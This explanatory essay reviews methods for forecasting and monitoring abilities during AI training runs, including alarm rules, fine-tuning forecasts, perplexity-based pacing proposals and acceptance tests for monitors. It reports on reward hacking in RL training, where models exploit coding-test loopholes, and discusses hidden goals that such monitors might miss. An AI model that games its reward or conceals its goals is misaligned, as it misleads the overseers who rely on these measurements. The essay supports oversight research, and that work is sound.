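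In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from ordinary training statistics in models about the size of GPT-2. Abahana compared a model's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints and counted a case as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a judge's score fell. The predictor used only information from the earlier checkpoint, such as the scores, the answer's length and variety, and the reward model's uncertainty.

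The predictor's ROC-AUC was 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen hacking case above a randomly chosen ordinary one 82% of the time. It would be less useful in practice than this suggests, because only 6.6% of the test cases were hacking. At the reported threshold, it caught 79% of them, but only 17% of its alarms were correct. Out of 1,000 cases, it would catch 52 of the 66 hacking cases and raise about 260 false alarms.

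Even these figures may be optimistic. Abahana split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs could appear in both the training and test sets. Part of the success may also come from regression to the mean. An answer with an unusually high judge score and low reward is likely to be followed by one with a lower score and higher reward, which the definition counts as hacking. The study's more useful finding may be that averages hide failures. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking occurred on individual prompts but did not show in the checkpoint averages.

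A much more accurate forecast comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, who predict when hacking will take over before the run even starts. They define the event as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole. Their simulator stores, for each coding problem, the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole or do neither. At each step it draws a batch of attempts *B* and updates these probabilities *S*, in simplified form, by

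$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, β adds new ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The simulator learns both from a few real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the outcome of eight unseen training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. The model's initial hacking rate wasn't enough to predict the timing, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also mattered.

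This is a real forecast for a language model, made without internal measurements. But it works because the new recipes draw on the same pool of problems, and because a program can recognise the two loopholes and count how often the model uses them, whereas there is nothing comparable to count for a hidden goal.

### What synthetic tasks could settle

The maze is well suited to testing whether the LLC differs between goals that earn equal reward. Researchers could train one group of mice with the cheese always in the corner and another with the cheese in varied places, then keep only the mice that always take a shortest path when the cheese is in the corner. They would estimate every LLC on corner episodes alone, so all the mice would have the same regret on the data used for the estimate. If the two groups' LLCs overlapped heavily even in the maze, there would be little reason to expect a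 usable signal in a language model.

A second experiment could look for the change of goal directly. Researchers would train mice to seek the cheese wherever it is, then continue training with the cheese always in the corner. At each checkpoint they would test the mice with the cheese elsewhere, without training on those tests. If some mice gradually began seeking the corner instead, the researchers would know when the goal changed and could check whether the LLC had moved first. They could measure the false-alarm rate on the mice that kept seeking the cheese. These controls are essential because the LLC also falls in mice whose goal stays the same.

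A positive result would apply to goals that a network learns from reward alone. Language models start reinforcement learning with traits picked up from human writing, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for malice and sycophancy long before any fine-tuning. A mouse in a maze has no such traits to strengthen, so training one can't show how a few thousand examples of bad financial advice make a model generally malicious. Studying that requires models pretrained on human text, with checkpoints saved throughout fine-tuning and tests on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

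## Using a warning during a frontier run

An alarm during a frontier run helps only if the developer can act on it in time. Barez and colleagues set out a four-step loop for this. The developer monitors a quantity, such as a test score or a progress measure, at successive checkpoints. Before the run, the developer defines an acceptable range for that quantity and a response if it leaves the range. If it does, the developer intervenes, perhaps by filtering the data, changing the architecture, or returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming with a different set-up. Finally, the developer re-evaluates the model to verify that the unwanted ability is gone and that further training doesn't bring it back. The survey found no published system that does all of this at scale, although separate studies have demonstrated individual steps.

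### The decision at each step

| Step | What the developer must decide | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Which abilities to watch, and how often | Staff time and extra tests | The ability forms unnoticed |
| Set limits | Which reading triggers which response | An unnecessary pause | The response starts too late |
| Intervene | What to change, and how far back to go | Lost training days and perhaps lost useful abilities | The ability keeps developing |
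| Re-evaluate | What evidence is enough to resume | More delay for a model without the problem | A release that the developer wrongly believes is safe |

How strict the limits should be depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm. For memorisation, Barez and colleagues describe research that favours catching as many cases as possible. A miss means training a full model that leaks a passage, while a false alarm only means discarding a cheap trial run. This reasoning is less straightforward during a frontier run, because a false alarm can delay the expensive run itself.

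Some of the best evidence for the intervention step comes from Deep Ignorance, which the survey also describes. Deep Ignorance trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of a 550-billion-token dataset, removing text that served as a proxy for knowledge about biological hazards. The filtered models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, which was hard to bring out even with deliberate fine-tuning.

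But that project filtered the data from the start. If the material is spread evenly through the data, a model will already have trained on half of it by the time an alarm sounds halfway through the run, and the developer would have to restart to get a model that has trained on none of it. Filtering the remaining data might slow the ability's development without preventing it. Filtering can also have side effects. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise the information that remained.

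Before changing the main run, the developer could briefly train two copies of the checkpoint, one with the suspect data and one without. If the precursor grows equally in both, the suspect data probably aren't causing the growth. If each branch lasts 1% of the run, the two branches add about 2% to the compute.

Re-evaluation shouldn't rely on the internal signal that raised the alarm. An algorithm can persist during training while the components that carry it out change, so the signal may fade only because other components have taken over. Suppressing a precursor may also fail to remove the ability, as the BERT models that learned some grammar without the usual attention structure suggest. A better check would be to test the model's behaviour again, including after fine-tuning that tries to restore the ability.

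### Behavioural tests

A stage detector has to do better than testing the model often. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the model writes 1,000 tokens for each, or 10 million tokens in total. Producing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so running the test at 1,000 checkpoints would take about as much computation as training on 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token run. Text generation uses hardware less efficiently than training does, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it would probably still be below the 0.2% for the least demanding schedule of LLC estimates considered earlier.

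Tests compare less favourably with an LLC estimate as the list of abilities grows, because the estimate needs no such list. A hundred tests of this size would add about 2%.

Behavioural tests can also miss rare behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which extrapolates from the queries in a small sample that are most likely to bring out the harmful behaviour. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, and researchers have used this to extrapolate over as much as a thousandfold increase in queries. This method estimates how a given model will behave in wide use, but doesn't forecast what the model will learn with further training.

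### Bringing an ability forward

A checkpoint may fail a test even though a little extra training on the task would let it pass. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) based a forecasting method on this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned checkpoints that still scored at chance and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it did without fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, it appeared in even weaker models.

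They describe a model's score on a task as flat until its pretraining loss *L* falls below some value *E*, after which the score rises in a straight line:

$$\text{score}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

*B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the slope. *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

The researchers fine-tune several checkpoints on different amounts of data and fit *k*, α and *C* to the results. They then extrapolate to the few examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to show the ability without any fine-tuning.

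Snell and colleagues tested the method with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. Their predictions of *E* were within 0.1 nats on all four, and often much closer. In some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On two of the benchmarks, the jump remained under a continuous score, so rescoring the answers wouldn't have been enough to predict it.

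They also found that models of different sizes performed similarly if they had the same pretraining loss. A developer could therefore use early checkpoints from the run being monitored. At a constant rate of training, the fourfold range means that a checkpoint from day 25 of a 100-day run could in principle forecast an ability that would emerge on day 100. As a share of the run, that is far more notice than Howe's precursor gave.

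A small error in the loss could put the predicted date off by weeks, because loss falls slowly late in training. If each quadrupling of compute lowers the loss by 0.13 nats, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of 2.9 in compute. An ability predicted for day 60 could then appear as early as day 21 or long after the run has ended. With an error of 0.02 nats, the range would be about day 48 to day 74.

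All four benchmarks also measure abilities that larger models already had, so Snell and colleagues could check their forecasts. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer would need suitable training examples and would have to build and guard a model that has the ability. Forecasts from smaller models also require a specified task. A stage detector could still help where nobody has written a test, or where fine-tuning doesn't reveal an ability that is about to form. It could also help narrow down when an event will happen if the fine-tuning forecast gives a wide range.

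### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Developers already record the loss throughout a run, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using it in safety policy as well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and published the figures for the company's base models, which have completed only pretraining. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

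*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 nats a year, about seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

That bend appears between models plotted by date, so it isn't evidence of a transition within any training run. It may not reflect a sudden change in how well training works, either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text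 into tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would help test gw's explanation.

Even a perfectly measured loss is little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear, because a smooth average can hide narrow transitions, as it did in the 500-subtask dataset. An ability that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000 would lower the average by only 0.0002 nats, about half a day's improvement on OpenAI's recent trend. A jump in the average would be good evidence that something broad had changed or that the run had a fault.

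Loss is more useful as a scale for placing abilities that researchers have already studied, and Snell and colleagues use it this way. Researchers still have to find where each ability falls on the scale. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, complained that nobody had predicted where the abilities on OpenAI's chart would fall.

The figures also say nothing about what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A table from Anthropic, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), shows how much this omits:

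| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and it also outscores GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. A monitor based on pretraining loss would have missed any transition that produced this gain. It would also miss the changes in reward hacking and character described in the previous section.

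Something similar seems to happen in open models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the abilities of reasoning models with the same base perplexity still rise about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure this applies to closed models.

Using loss as a limit would also give developers a reason to manipulate it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would predict ordinary text badly and appear weaker than it is. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none. According to oaoage, Anthropic worries that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

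A company monitoring its own training run can avoid most of these problems by running the behavioural tests at fixed times and also each time the loss falls by a set amount, such as 0.01 nats. The loss trigger would concentrate tests in periods when the model is improving quickly, and the fixed times would cover the rest.

### A plan for copying

Copying with induction heads is the ability with the best-tested forecast, so it makes a good rehearsal, even though no developer would want to prevent it. A plan based on Howe's rules could run as follows:

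1. The developer counts the ability as present when the model's advantage on repeated random sequences reaches 2 nats at two checks in a row.
2. The alarm goes off when a first-layer head reaches a previous-token score of 0.10 and copying has begun to improve at the same check.
3. The forecast is that the ability will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step.
4. On an alarm, software saves the checkpoint and starts two branches, one on the normal data and one on data with repeated passages removed.
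5. The developer checks that the normal branch gains the ability within the forecast range and the other doesn't, then returns the second branch to normal data to see how soon the ability appears.

If the normal branch never learns to copy, the warning was false, and the only loss is the compute used to run the branches. Removing repetition is easy in a synthetic language but much harder in real text, where names and phrases recur in almost every document.

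A frontier run of 15 trillion tokens in 100 days processes about 104 million tokens a minute. With batches of 2,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives a start for induction heads at about 130 updates, or 20 minutes into the run. This is only a rough guide, because these batches are about eight times larger than any they tested. If the alarm came 84% of the way to that point, it would give about three minutes of notice, enough only for an automatic response.

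The short notice hardly matters for such an early ability, because a developer who missed the event could restart the run and lose less than an hour. Notice matters more later, when going back means losing more training. Suppose an ability is due on day 60 and the developer has a checkpoint from day 45, before its precursor formed. Under Howe's rule, the alarm would come on day 51, and the developer could go back then and lose six days of training instead of the 15 they would lose by going back on day 60.

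The developer also loses part of the notice to ordinary delays:

$$\text{usable notice}=\text{lead time}-\text{time between checks}-\text{time to analyse and decide}$$

In the day-60 example, the lead time could be as short as five and a half days. With daily checks, two days of analysis and one day to decide, a day and a half would remain in the worst case. With weekly checks, the ability could appear before anyone saw the alarm.

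### A hundred alarms

A real monitor would watch many abilities. Suppose it tracks 100 signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a run where its event doesn't happen. If none of the events happens, the developer should expect five false alarms on average. If the signals are independent, the chance of a run with no false alarms is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Related signals would tend to go off together, which makes runs with no false alarms more common but leaves the average at five.

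The 5% has to be a false-alarm rate per run. If each signal had a 5% chance of a false alarm at every daily check, a 100-day run would produce about 500 false alarms.

Now suppose that two of the 100 abilities do emerge and that the monitor catches 90% of such events. The developer can expect 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about 27% of alarms would be correct. If every alarm led to a two-day pause, the false ones would add almost ten days to the run.

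It is hard to show that each signal's false-alarm rate is low enough. With 100 independent signals, each would need a rate of about 0.05% to keep the chance of any false alarm during the run to 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that one signal meets this rate would take about 6,000 blocked runs without a false alarm.

A follow-up test is more practical. When an alarm goes off, the developer could run a larger behavioural test and the fine-tuning forecast while training continues. If this confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 1.6 correct and 0.5 false alarms remain, so 77% of confirmed alarms are correct. However, the two stages together catch 81% of events instead of 90%, and the follow-up leaves less time to act.

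The developer can then match the response to the strength of the evidence. A response is worthwhile if

$$p\,S>C$$

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is correct, *S* is the harm that responding now would avoid, and *C* is the cost of responding. With *p* at 27%, the avoided harm has to be at least 3.7 times the cost. Saving a checkpoint and testing more often would easily meet this condition for most dangerous abilities. A long pause might meet it only after the follow-up. The developer should write these responses down before the run, when nobody yet has a reason to explain an alarm away.

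### An acceptance test

A buyer or regulator could require a monitor to meet these conditions before relying on it:

1. The supplier names each event, the test for it and the score that counts, and publishes the alarm rules with a time stamp before anyone trains the test runs.
2. In 59 new runs where a named event happens, the monitor raises the right alarm beforehand every time. With 95% confidence, this puts the rate of misses below 5%. One miss is acceptable if there are 93 runs.
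3. In 59 new runs where none of the events happens, the whole monitor, including any follow-up tests, confirms no alarm. At least half of these should be runs where a precursor forms for some other purpose.
4. The buyer chooses some of the learning rates, batch sizes and datasets, and the supplier doesn't see them beforehand.
5. The shortest notice in the test runs, converted to the speed of the frontier run, is longer than the time the developer needs to check, analyse and decide.
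6. The monitor gives more notice, or catches more events, than behavioural tests and fine-tuning forecasts that use the same amount of compute. It also dates events better than a guess based on earlier runs.
7. The supplier correctly forecasts an event in a model at least ten times larger than any used to build the monitor.
8. The buyer triggers an unannounced alarm during a real run, and the developer's staff carry out the agreed response, including the re-evaluation.

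Testing the whole monitor in the third condition avoids assuming that its signals are independent. If each test run uses one ten-thousandth of the frontier run's compute, the 118 runs for one event add about 1.2% to that compute. A monitor for many events would need more runs with events, though one run could be used to test several events.

Howe's induction forecaster would meet the first condition and part of the fourth, since Howe published the rules in advance and tested them on new configurations. It falls short on the third, since only ten of the 33 blocked runs had a precursor that was useful for something else. It also hasn't forecast an event in a large model.

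An outside tester needs access to the developer's logs and may not be free to publish what they show. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

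A training monitor would have the same problem, since its logs could reveal a lot about how a company trains its models. The results of the acceptance test are easier to publish because they consist mainly of the numbers of runs, misses and false alarms, and the shortest notice given.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could apply a test like this one. Anthropic proposes to share three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An outsider couldn't tell from these how often the company tests its checkpoints or which result would stop a run, so the evaluators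 would have to ask for both.
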